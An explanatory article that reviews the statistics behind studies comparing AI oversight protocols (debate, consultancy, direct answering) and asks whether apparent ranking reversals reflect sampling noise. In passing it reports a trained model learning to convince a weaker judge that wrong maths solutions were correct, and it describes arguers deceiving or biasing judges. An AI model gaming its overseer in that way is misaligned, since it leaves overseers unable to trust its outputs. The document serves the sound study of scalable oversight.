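# How statistically reliable are reported reversals in oversight protocol rankings?

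## How oversight protocols are compared and what counts as a reversal

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more than whoever is checking its work. Developers train language models largely by having people or other models rate their outputs, and a rating helps only if the rater can tell a good output from a bad one. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* uses the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A reader who doesn't follow the science can't tell whether the report is correct, so they can't give feedback that would improve the next one.

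An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which a weaker judge uses stronger AIs, or human experts standing in for them, to decide on an answer. Researchers have been comparing these protocols since the early 2020s, and their rankings don't agree. A protocol that wins with one kind of task or judge loses or draws with another. The best protocol may depend on the circumstances, but a ranking can also flip because the experimenters asked too few questions or made an arbitrary choice.

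### One question under three protocols

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had human judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. One question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy in "The Cool War", sold small arms to the Cubans. Of the judge's two options, answer A (the correct one) was that Pashkov wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and answer B was that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

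In direct answering, the judge sees only the question and the two answers. Michael and colleagues didn't run this as a separate condition, but they asked judges for their probabilities before anyone had argued, which is nearly equivalent. On the Pashkov question, the judge started at 50/50. The stories are fictional, so general knowledge helps little, and in 91% of the debates the judge's starting probability was between 45% and 55%.

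In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two debaters argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. Here the debaters were people who could read the story and show the judge short verified quotes. Debater A quoted a passage about the arrest of two Cuban agents and the discovery of a cache of small arms. Debater B quoted the sale, where Pashkov tells the Cubans that his side favours any disturbance close to the United States. The judge at first favoured B at 70%. Then A pointed out that the sale comes earlier in the story than the arrests, and quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice lifted from the Cubans in a stolen car. B never responded to this, and the judge finished at 99% for A.

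In consultancy, a single consultant argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, without telling the judge which. On the Pashkov question, the consultant had to defend B. The judge heard about the arms sale and the hoped-for disturbance near the United States, but there was no opponent to bring up the planted invoice, and the judge did not reach the right answer.

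Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts by hand, so they show how the protocols work but not how often each one succeeds. Consultancy is worth testing because it resembles ordinary use of a chatbot. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the position of a consultancy judge.

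### How experimenters score a protocol

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's final answer is correct. Measuring it requires questions whose answers the experimenters already know. Most studies use questions with two options, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The choice of wrong option affects the difficulty. QuALITY, the dataset behind the Pashkov question, offers four answers per question, and Michael and colleagues kept the correct one and the wrong one that careful readers had most often marked as the best distractor. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024) generally paired the correct answer with a random wrong one when they converted multiple-choice datasets to two options.

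Accuracy for consultancy is an average over honest and dishonest consultants, so Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran each question with both in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. A judge who always believed the consultant would score exactly 50%. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) complain that this makes consultancy fairly easy to beat, because hearing both sides every time ought to be better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They also object to using judge accuracy as the measure, because a judge who simply trusted whatever an AI chose to say would be highly accurate with today's mostly truthful models but would provide no oversight.

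The Pashkov question has information asymmetry, meaning that the debaters or consultant can read a source text that the judge cannot. This is a convenient way to make a judge "weaker" even when judge and debaters are equally clever, but it also favors debate in comparisons with direct answering. Khan and colleagues found that without the story, AI judges answering directly got 48% right and human judges 60%, which leaves debate plenty of room to help just by passing on quotes.

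Many questions have no hidden text, so any gap between judge and debater has to come from ability. Kenton and colleagues tested nine tasks, sampling 128 questions from each. Three tasks had a hidden text, five had none and covered subjects like school mathematics, formal logic and common misconceptions, and the ninth used images that everyone could see. One dataset of graduate-level science questions appears twice, once with an expert's explanation that only the debaters can read and once without it. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5, so the accuracies are now out of date. More recently, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue before both human and AI judges, again without a hidden text.

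### Why the ranking matters

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model learned to convince it that wrong solutions were correct. Adding a critic who argued against each solution kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when training on the true answers. To get these gains, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, spent half of each training batch on the critic, and had to limit the length of critiques because the critic otherwise learned to win on almost every problem.

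A developer would accept those costs only where debate gives better judgments. If rankings truly reverse between tasks or judges, the developer needs a rule for choosing a protocol case by case. If the apparent reversals are noise, such a rule would be fitted to chance results. The same issue arises with new protocols. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports a method that beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of dataset, judge and consultants. The other two might be conditions where the method fails, or they might reflect the random variation that any twelve comparisons would show.

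### What a reversal is

Take two protocols, A and B, judged on the same questions. For each question, score +1 if only A led the judge to the right answer, −1 if only B did, and 0 if both did or neither did. The average of these scores is the paired difference, and it equals A's accuracy minus B's. Write *D* for the average in the questions actually asked, and *δ* for the value it would settle on with an unlimited supply of questions of the same kind. There is a reversal between condition 1 and condition 2 when

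*δ*₁ > 0 and *δ*₂ < 0,

or the same with the signs swapped. The conditions might be two types of task, two judges or two sorts of debater. (Some studies ran their protocols on different sets of questions. An ordinary difference between two accuracies then has to serve, and it is usually noisier.)

A reversal is defined by *δ*, the true difference, but papers can report only *D*, the observed difference. The definition also requires a change of sign. If debate beats direct answering by 12 points on one task and by 2 on another, its advantage is smaller on the second, but it ranks first on both. If the advantage falls from 12 points to zero, a developer who uses debate everywhere will at worst waste some computation. Using debate everywhere makes judgments worse only if the advantage becomes negative, for example by going from +12 to −6.

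Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, give a good example of a vanishing advantage. They compared a proposer-and-critic form of debate with consultancy on programming and logic problems, using five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct and incorrect solutions. Debate gained 7 to 16 points on three pairings, and the differences on the other two were +1.4 and −0.2. Elasky and colleagues rightly read both as no effect, even though the second is negative.

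### Telling a difference from chance

Suppose a judge model answers 100 questions after a debate and the same 100 directly. It gets 55 right both ways, 20 wrong both ways, 16 right only after debate, and 9 right only when answering directly. Its accuracy is 71% with debate and 64% without, so the difference, *D*, is 7 points.

A different 100 questions would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error measures how far *D* typically strays from *δ* for that reason. Here it is

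√[(0.16 + 0.09 − 0.07²) / 100] ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly two standard errors below the estimate to two above, which in this case means from about −3 to +17. If researchers repeated the whole study many times and drew an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. This one includes zero and some negative values, so the data are compatible with debate being slightly worse.

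If the two protocols are equally good, each of the 25 questions on which they disagree is like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the chance that 25 such tosses would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 9, in either direction, which is about 23%. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, so this result isn't significant. People often misread the 23% as the probability that the protocols are equally good.

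A large p-value also does not show that there is no difference, because the study may have had little chance of detecting one. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose debate's true advantage were 7 points and disagreements stayed this common. By the usual approximation, a study with 100 questions would then reach significance only about 30% of the time. A study with 400 questions would do so about 80% of the time, which is a common target for power.

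A study's statistical power depends on the size of the effect it assumes. Carro and colleagues planned their human experiment to have 80% power to detect whether the protocol's effect depends on the judge's prior belief. They calculated that this required at least 200 participants, 20 in each of ten groups, and they recruited 507. The calculation assumed a medium effect. For answers that are either right or wrong, with accuracy near 50%, this means that group accuracies typically differ by about 12 percentage points from what the separate effects of protocol and belief would predict. That is large by the standards of this literature, and the calculated power would be much lower for smaller effects.

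False reversals most often come from comparing a significant result with a non-significant one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, with a p-value below 1%. Among sceptical judges, the advantage was 4.7 points, with a p-value of 20%. Both differences favour debate, although only the first is statistically significant. If the sessions are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the sceptics runs from about −4 to +14 points, which includes both a small disadvantage for debate and an advantage nearly as big as the one among mainstream judges. Showing that the sign changes requires a separate test of the two differences.

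### The reported reversals

Five published results are candidates for a reversal, some much more plausible than others:

- Debate against direct answering, by task: Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate does better when there is a hidden text, while the results are mixed when there is none.
- Debate against direct answering, by judge: in the same experiments without a hidden text, debate helped a mid-strength judge and hurt both the weakest judge and the strongest.
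- Debate against consultancy, by debater: Michael and colleagues found debate ahead when people did the arguing, but not when GPT-4 did.
- Debate against consultancy in open-role protocols, where the AI chooses which answer to defend: Kenton and colleagues found judges a little better off with consultancy when the AI picks the right answer and much better off with debate when it picks the wrong one.
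- Debate against consultancy, by group of human judges: Rahman and colleagues found a larger advantage for debate among people with mainstream beliefs than among sceptics.

Experiments with newer models have added more possible reversals. Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy over its initial answers but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's. They also prompted Claude Sonnet 4 with either a true or a false general belief about the topic. It was more accurate after debate than after consultancy when the belief was true, and less accurate when the belief was false.

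## Sampling error in small question sets

The experiments behind these candidate reversals are small. Kenton and colleagues asked 128 questions per task, and Michael and colleagues collected 96 human consultancies. With samples this small, the random choice of questions can change measured accuracy by several percentage points.

If a judge's true accuracy is *p* and the experimenters draw *n* questions at random, the standard error of the observed accuracy is

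√[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*].

When two protocols run on separate sets of questions, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂].

Multiplying either one by 1.96 gives the 95% margin on each side of the estimate. These are the margins when true accuracy is 75%:

| Questions per protocol | Margin for one accuracy | Margin for a difference between two |
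|---|---|---|
| 47 | ±12.4 points | ±17.5 points |
| 128 | ±7.5 points | ±10.6 points |
| 400 | ±4.2 points | ±6.0 points |
| 640 | ±3.4 points | ±4.7 points |

Halving a margin of error takes four times as many questions. Kenton and colleagues would have 640 questions if they pooled their five text tasks without a hidden source. Asking both protocols the same questions also narrows the margin, because a hard question then lowers both accuracies. If exactly one protocol is right on a quarter of the questions, the margin for a paired difference on 128 questions is about ±8.7 points instead of ±10.6. Even the smaller margin is larger than many of the differences people want to explain.

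### Human debate against human consultancy

Michael and colleagues used human debaters and found that judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. They report p = 0.04 from a proportion test, a standard way to compare two percentages.

Checking that figure requires the counts, which are reconstructed here from rounded percentages. For consultancy, only 71 correct verdicts out of 96 rounds to 74%. For debate, 129 and 130 out of 154 both round to 84%, but 130 fits the error analysis better. Michael and colleagues tagged the causes of every wrong verdict, and their percentages for debate (4, 8, 13, 17, 21, 25 and so on) match fractions of 24 after rounding. The percentages for consultancy are all multiples of four, which fits 25 errors. So there were probably 24 wrong verdicts in debate and 25 in consultancy.

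With those counts the difference is 10.5 points and p is 0.043, in line with the published value. Now change one judgment:

| Correct debates | Correct consultancies | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 of 154 | 71 of 96 | 10.5 points | 0.043 |
| 129 of 154 | 71 of 96 | 9.8 points | 0.059 |
| 130 of 154 | 72 of 96 | 9.4 points | 0.066 |

The result would no longer be significant if one more judge had been mistaken in a debate, or one fewer in a consultancy. In the second row, the percentages reported in the paper would still have been 84% and 74%.

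The choice of formula matters just as much. Many statistics packages apply a continuity correction to this test by default because counts are whole numbers, and this raises p to 0.063. The ordinary 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to 20.9 points, even though the uncorrected test is significant. They disagree because the test assumes that the two accuracies are equal and pools them, which gives a standard error of 5.2 points, while the interval allows them to differ, which gives 5.3. A third method, which combines a separate interval for each accuracy, gives an interval of +0.3 to +21.2 points.

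The best estimate still favors debate by about 10 points, and p-values of 0.043 and 0.059 are nearly the same evidence. Small changes can also lower the p-value. Michael and colleagues attributed three of the debates that judges got wrong, and one of the consultancies, at least partly to a bad question, such as one whose marked answer was plainly wrong. Dropping those four sessions would lower p to about 0.025, though a fair cleanup would also have to drop any bad questions that judges got right. The data fit anything from no advantage to a very large one, and whether the p-value falls below 5% depends on a judge or two.

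The number of debates is slightly uncertain, because Michael and colleagues give it as 154 in their main table and 155 in a later one. If the judge got the extra debate right, p is 0.040, and if the judge got it wrong, p is 0.056. The count of 24 errors suggests that the judge got it right. New York University's archive holds the released data, *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*, so a recount could settle which total is correct.

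Differences between the judges in the two protocols could also have affected the result. The team didn't develop the consultancy condition until June 2023, four months after it began collecting debates, and the participants changed in the meantime. A run of weak judges during the summer could have made consultancy look bad. To check this, Michael and colleagues fitted a model that gives each judge a general level of skill and lets that skill vary by protocol. The estimated gap hardly changed, and its p-value was 0.0487. For a typical judge, the model's coefficients imply about 86% accuracy in debate and 75% in consultancy. Differences between judges therefore probably don't explain the result, but allowing for them doesn't make it any more secure.

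### When the usual interval breaks down

The formulas above rely on the normal approximation, which treats the observed accuracy as a draw from a bell curve centered on the true accuracy. This works tolerably for accuracies near 75% and samples in the hundreds, but badly for small samples and for accuracies near 100%. AI evaluations often have both.

In an extreme case from Michael and colleagues, the two best judges decided a combined 36 human debates and got every one right. With *p* = 1, the formula gives a standard error of zero and a 95% interval from 100% to 100%, but 36 correct decisions don't prove that a judge is infallible. An exact calculation, which finds the true accuracies that would make a perfect score reasonably likely, gives an interval from about 90% to 100%.

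A judge with a true accuracy of 95% has a 16% chance of answering 36 out of 36 questions correctly. When that happens, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width that excludes the true accuracy, so an interval that should fail 5% of the time fails at least 16% of the time. Imperfect scores can also cause problems. For 45 right out of 47, the upper end of the interval is above 101%. Intervals based on the score method or on exact binomial probabilities avoid both problems and take no more work to compute, so there is little reason to use the normal approximation on a few dozen questions.

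### The null results of 2022

Before the 2023 experiment, some of the same researchers had tried shorter debates on questions from the same collection, QuALITY, and found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers, with up to three supporting quotes each. Judges had 90 seconds with the whole story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotes, and some saw the quotes and the arguments. Judges did best with the quotes but no arguments.

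This experiment was far larger than the one in 2023. The released dataset contains 1,472 questions with two arguments each, and three workers judged each question. Parrish and colleagues grouped the questions by how they chose the wrong answer and report accuracy for each of the three groups. Arguments lowered accuracy relative to quotes alone in all three, by 1.6, 2.8 and 4.6 points. The first group held about half of the questions, so the overall drop was between 2.2 and 3.1 points.

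They give no interval, but we can estimate a rough one by assuming that each question had three judgments in every condition. If those judgments were fully independent, the margin on the drop would be about ±1.9 points. If the second and third added nothing to the first, it would be about ±3.2 points. Even with the wider margin, the effect of adding arguments lies between about −6 and +1 points, which rules out a large benefit from one round of arguments in this setting. This makes the null result fairly informative, since most non-significant results in this literature cannot rule out a large benefit.

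A single round of arguments leaves no chance for rebuttal, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments by ten professional writers in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They selected the better half of 32 trial judges, gave them five minutes per judgment, and allowed them to abstain. With a weak incentive to abstain, judges who had read arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7%, and abstained 7.1%. Judges who had only the story and quotes were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. Excluding abstentions, accuracy was 77.7% with the arguments and counter-arguments and 81.0% without them. With a stronger incentive to abstain, the two accuracy rates were practically identical, at about 83%.

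Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of the arguments, the counter-arguments or the incentive on accuracy after excluding abstentions. The size of effect this result can rule out depends on the number of judgments. If there were 400 per condition, the confidence interval for the 3.3-point drop under the weak incentive would run from about −9 to +2.5 points. An interval that wide would not support the abstract's conclusion that debate "is not a helpful format" for reading comprehension, and the small number of judges adds further uncertainty.

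These results appear to conflict with the 2023 one. One-turn debate has an estimated effect of about −2.6 points, with an upper limit near +1, while Michael and colleagues' estimate is +10.5, with a lower limit near zero, so the intervals barely overlap. If all the experiments had measured the same quantity, the 13-point gap between these two estimates would be about 2.3 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance.

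But the two studies measured different quantities. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus quotes with quotes alone. Their baseline judges could skim the story and see quotes selected for both answers, without any arguments written to mislead them. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. Debate can easily beat consultancy and still not help judges who already have a balanced set of quotes.

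Michael and colleagues offer other explanations for the different outcome. Their debates continued until the judge chose to stop, so a debater always had to expect another rebuttal. Judges could ask questions, and they had to rely on the debaters because they couldn't skim the story. The experiments differed in all of these ways, and in their baselines, so we can't tell from the data which difference mattered.

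Judges in the 2023 experiment began close to 50/50 and finished debates with 84% accuracy. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a gain that large over 154 debates, so judges who can't see the story do learn something from a debate about it. The claim that they learn more from a debate than from a consultant is shaky.

### Was the 2023 result really negative?

Samuel Bowman, who worked on all three experiments, called the first null result a "very slight update" toward thinking that debate is hard to use in practice (Bowman 2022, *A Small Negative Result on Debate*). After the two-turn result, Bowman added that the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task with such limits on time and discussion. In the comments, Paul Christiano strongly suspected that debates with more turns could handle these questions. The 84% accuracy in 2023 is consistent with that suspicion,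 but the experiment also changed in other ways, so it isn't a clean test.

habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*, shared the 2023 paper on the AI Alignment Forum, and one reader in the online discussion called it a "de-facto negative result". The reader pointed out that the paper had four settings but reported a significant difference in accuracy for only one pair of them, with p = 0.04. The reader also suspected that academic incentives had guaranteed a positive spin whatever the data showed.

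A co-author replied that the team did consider the result positive, because human debate against human consultancy was the comparison where they had expected a clear difference from the start. They hadn't corrected for multiple comparisons and would have liked more data, but each human debate took around two person-hours. The knowledge gap between debaters and judges was also modest, at one short story, and a persistent judge can often catch a lying consultant. On this view, a real advantage for debate would be hard to see in such an experiment, so finding one at all is encouraging. Another commenter noted that the same group had already published two null results with "does not help" and "doesn't help" in the titles, which counts against the theory that they would have spun this one.

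The charge of spin looks weak on that record, but the complaint about precision is correct.

Human debates are expensive, which explains the small sample but doesn't make the estimate more certain. A second co-author argued that careful judging would have avoided many of the errors in debates, and cited two judges with perfect scores as a sign that debate could reach 90% or more. Judges surely differ in skill, but these two were singled out for their scores, and the best two of many judges will usually look better than they are.

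### Exaggerated effects and wrong signs

A small study can also overstate the differences it finds. With a standard error of 5.3 points, an estimate has to reach about 10.5 points to be significant. If the true advantage is 5 points, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least twice the true value.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe two ways a statistically significant estimate can mislead. It can have the wrong sign (a type S error) or the wrong magnitude (a type M error). They measure type M error with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. They recommend taking the assumed true effect from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may already be inflated.

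Rahman and colleagues reported advantages for debate over consultancy of 4.7 and 15.2 points, which suggest that 5 or 10 points is a reasonable guess at the true advantage, and 2 is worth including for caution. The table applies Gelman and Carlin's method to a study with the same standard error as the 2023 comparison. The last column adds the chance that two independent studies of this size would rank the protocols in opposite orders, even though the true advantage is the same in both.

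| True advantage of debate | Power | Average size of a significant estimate | Significant estimates with the wrong sign | Two studies disagree on the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7% | 13 points | 15% | 46% |
| 5 points | 15% | 13 points | 1% | 29% |
| 10 points | 46% | 15 points | under 0.1% | 6% |

Statistically significant estimates average 13 to 15 points whatever the true effect is, so their size is a poor guide to it. Significant results rarely have the wrong sign unless the true effect is tiny, but estimates in general often do, which matters more for reversals. If one protocol had a true advantage of 5 points in both of two such studies, the pair would still show an apparent reversal 29% of the time. The standard error is almost the same for the difference between two protocols tested on separate sets of 128 questions at 75% accuracy.

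*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these measures don't help researchers design studies or interpret results properly, and that other statistics are better, such as the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would be significant. For the 2023 comparison, the critical effect size is the 10.5 points given above, almost exactly what Michael and colleagues observed. Both approaches imply that readers shouldn't take 10 points as the likely advantage in a repeat of the experiment.

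### A larger experiment on biased judging

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with human judges. The experiment tests whether a debater can gain votes by exploiting a bias in the judge. It doesn't compare debate with another protocol, but the size of the effect is useful to compare with the differences between protocols.

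Liu and colleagues took four detective stories with known culprits and had language models debate who was guilty, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four tactics: anchoring the judge on facts from the opening, committing logical fallacies, using jargon, or being long-winded. They made two versions for each tactic and side of each debate, which with the four unaltered debates gave 68 dialogues. They kept a rewrite only if it moved the verdict of at least one of six language models toward the manipulated side and moved none away, so the experiment measures the effect of manipulations that had already worked on at least one model.

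After exclusions, 369 people each judged one dialogue. Participants chose side A 66.9% of the time when it used a tactic and 49.7% of the time when side B did. Half of that gap is the average shift toward the side using the tactic: 8.6 points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 and p = 0.002. This is firmer evidence than the 2023 comparison, and changing one or two verdicts wouldn't overturn it. The size of the shift is still uncertain. A 3-point shift would be a minor problem, while a 14-point shift could cancel the whole measured advantage of debate over consultancy.

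The interval implies a standard error of about 2.9 points. The true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero for 80% power, so the experiment could reliably detect a pooled shift of about 8 points or more. If the true shift were 5 points, the estimate would have been significant only about 40% of the time, and the significant estimates would have averaged about one and a half times the true shift.

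The experiment was much weaker for single tactics, because only 72 to 76 people saw each one. The estimates were 11.1 points for long-windedness (interval −0.8 to 22.3), 9.2 for anchoring (−2.4 to 20.4), 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies (−3.9 to 18.0), and none was significant. With standard errors of 5.5 to 5.8 points, 80% power required a true effect of about 15 or 16 points. Liu and colleagues also found no evidence that the four effects differ (p = 0.956) and rightly call this inconclusive. The experiment could reliably detect a difference between two tactics only if it was around 22 points or more, and the largest observed difference was 4.

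These figures are all counts of participants, and there were only four stories. Accuracy ranged from 72% on the easiest story to 29% on the hardest, yet the main model has no term for the story. Its interval reflects how results might vary with new participants reading the same four stories, but they could vary a good deal more if the stories were also new.

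## Repeated questions and shared judges

Khan and colleagues ran a much bigger human experiment than the 2023 one. In its test phase, 21 people gave 953 judgments on debates and consultancies between GPT-4-Turbo models. These judges were right in about 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. If the 953 judgments were independent, the margin of error on that 10-point gap would be just under ±5 points. But the experiment had only 47 questions, so each one came up about 20 times.

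Every judge answered the same 47 questions once. The team split each judge's questions across four protocols: static debate, interactive debate, static consultancy and interactive consultancy. Judges read a finished transcript in the static versions and could comment between rounds in the interactive ones. The assignment rotated from judge to judge, so each question got between four and eight judgments under each protocol, about five on average. The models wrote a new transcript for every judgment.

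### What repetition costs

Some questions are hard for everyone, for example because the decisive evidence is difficult to quote. If four judges have already got such a question wrong, a fifth wrong answer tells us little that's new. Let *m* be the number of judgments per question under one protocol, and let *ρ* be the correlation between two judgments of the same question. Repetition then multiplies the variance of the measured accuracy by the design effect,

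1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. Five judgments on each of 47 questions make 235 judgments, but they carry only as much information as 235 / 2.2 ≈ 107 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.2, or about 48%, so the margin on an accuracy of 88% widens from ±4.2 to ±6.2 points. Adding more judges helps less and less, because at this *ρ*, 47 questions can never carry more information than 47 / 0.3 ≈ 157 independent judgments.

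One published comparison suggests that 0.3 is a realistic value for *ρ*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for related questions, on three tests of language models. The clustered errors were 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage; 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks each mathematics problem in ten languages; and 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage. Under the design effect formula, these ratios imply *ρ* of roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. MGSM, which gives the value of 0.3, is the closest parallel to several judges answering one question.

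Khan and colleagues' own results suggest that *ρ* may be below 0.3 for debate. When they pooled several judges' answers, weighted by confidence, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Voting can only fix errors that judges don't share. In a simple model where question difficulty follows a beta distribution, a majority of five judges who are each 88% accurate would be right 98.6% of the time if *ρ* were zero, 96% if it were 0.1, and 92% if it were 0.3. Weighting by confidence should do a bit better than a plain majority, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of *ρ*.

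### What pairing gives back

Repeated questions widen the interval, but asking the same questions under both protocols narrows it, which Miller calls a "free" reduction in variance. Kotawala (2026) found in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that, across 40 comparisons between language models, a paired analysis typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one to detect the same gap.

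How much pairing helps depends on whether the same questions are hard under both protocols. Call the correlation between a question's true accuracy in debate and its true accuracy in consultancy *r*. If the two protocols have similar variances, the design effect for the difference is about

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* − *mrρ*.

With five judgments per question and *ρ* = 0.3, this is 2.2 when *r* = 0, 1.45 when *r* = 0.5, and 0.7 when *r* = 1. At *r* = 0.8 the two effects cancel exactly, so the simple formula for independent judgments happens to be correct.

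There's some reason to doubt that *r* is close to 1 here. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong judgments. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotes. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An honest debater may have no trouble finding the evidence on a question where a dishonest consultant can easily hide it.

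### Item resampling

In practice nobody needs to know *ρ* or *r*, because the data already contain both. Item resampling, a form of the statistical method called the bootstrap, uses them automatically:

1. List the questions, and attach to each one all of its judgments under both protocols.
2. Draw as many questions as there are in the list, with replacement. Some will come up twice or more and others not at all. Each draw brings all of that question's judgments with it.
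3. Compute the accuracy of each protocol in this new sample, and subtract to get the paired difference.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the 95% interval.

Here is a toy version with four questions and five judgments per protocol:

| Question | Correct in debate | Correct in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

Debate is right 17 times out of 20 and consultancy 15 times, a difference of 10 percentage points. If the first draw is questions 1, 1, 3 and 4, debate is right 18 times and consultancy 14, and the difference is 20 points. If the next draw is questions 2, 3, 4 and 4, debate is right 15 times and consultancy 16, and the difference is −5 points. The second draw reverses the ranking, so the ranking depends on which questions the experimenters happened to ask.

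When resampling, it is crucial to keep each question's judgments together. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes model behavior, warns that resampling correlated rows one by one reproduces the understated variance that the method is supposed to fix. In one case, its per-response judgments were no longer available, so it computed the interval as if it had 52 observations, one per prompt, instead of 670. The same cautious approach to Khan and colleagues' 88% debate accuracy would use 47 observations and give an interval of about 76% to 95%.

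For consultancy, Khan and colleagues assigned honest and dishonest consultants at random for each judgment, so a question could look easy because it happened to get four honest consultants out of five. They corrected for this by computing accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaging the two. Anyone resampling the data should recompute that average in every draw.

For a plain difference in accuracy, the usual standard error of a paired difference works nearly as well as the bootstrap, provided that the judgments on each question are averaged so that each question counts once. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) now does paired and clustered comparisons directly from a table of items.

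Accounting for related comparisons sometimes leaves the conclusion unchanged. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranked language models on how well they propose research ideas, using 1,200 pairs of proposals from 200 groups. Resampling whole groups made the uncertainty intervals 11% to 27% wider, but the ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

The method is less reliable with few items. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, using 20 items with 84 responses each. For one interaction, p was 0.025 by the standard formula and 0.18 after resampling items, even though the effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples. The paper attributes the difference to a few resamples with almost no harmful responses and unstable standard errors, and it keeps 0.025 as its main result. That explanation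 is plausible, but the result isn't settled when two reasonable methods differ this much. Khan and colleagues used 47 questions, which is better than 20 but still not many.

### Stories and judges

Questions often come in groups too. Several questions about one story share its plot and quotable passages, so the analysis should resample whole stories, keeping each story's questions and their judgments together. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem in their human experiment by using only one question per story. In their experiments with AI judges they allowed up to five, so their 400 test questions may come from as few as 80 stories.

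After drawing a story, an analyst can keep its questions as they are (a clustered bootstrap) or redraw questions within it (a hierarchical bootstrap). *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the hierarchical version as more conservative. One reason is that differences between story averages already include random variation from which questions each story got, and redrawing the questions adds that variation again. Neither version works well with only a handful of groups. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which studies how a language model's errors change during training, resamples sentence templates and then items within them. It has only three or four templates per setting, so it also reports the simpler item-level intervals.

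Even a small correlation within groups can have a large effect when the groups are large. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, into its 14 subjects. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the paired difference had a within-subject correlation of only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, the design effect was 31.5. This raised the number of questions needed to separate the two models reliably from 432 to 13,621, which is more than the test contains.

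The same arithmetic applies to a judge who answers many questions. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, every judge saw nearly every question, so the same judges recur across questions. Resampling only questions gives an interval for new questions put to the same 21 people. To allow for new judges as well, an analyst can resample judges and questions separately, then weight each judgment by the number of times its judge was drawn multiplied by the number of times its question was drawn. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which tests whether agreement between models is a sign of accuracy, resampled its 53 model setups and then the cases within each. It notes that this handles the main source of dependence but isn't a full two-way resample, because the setups share cases.

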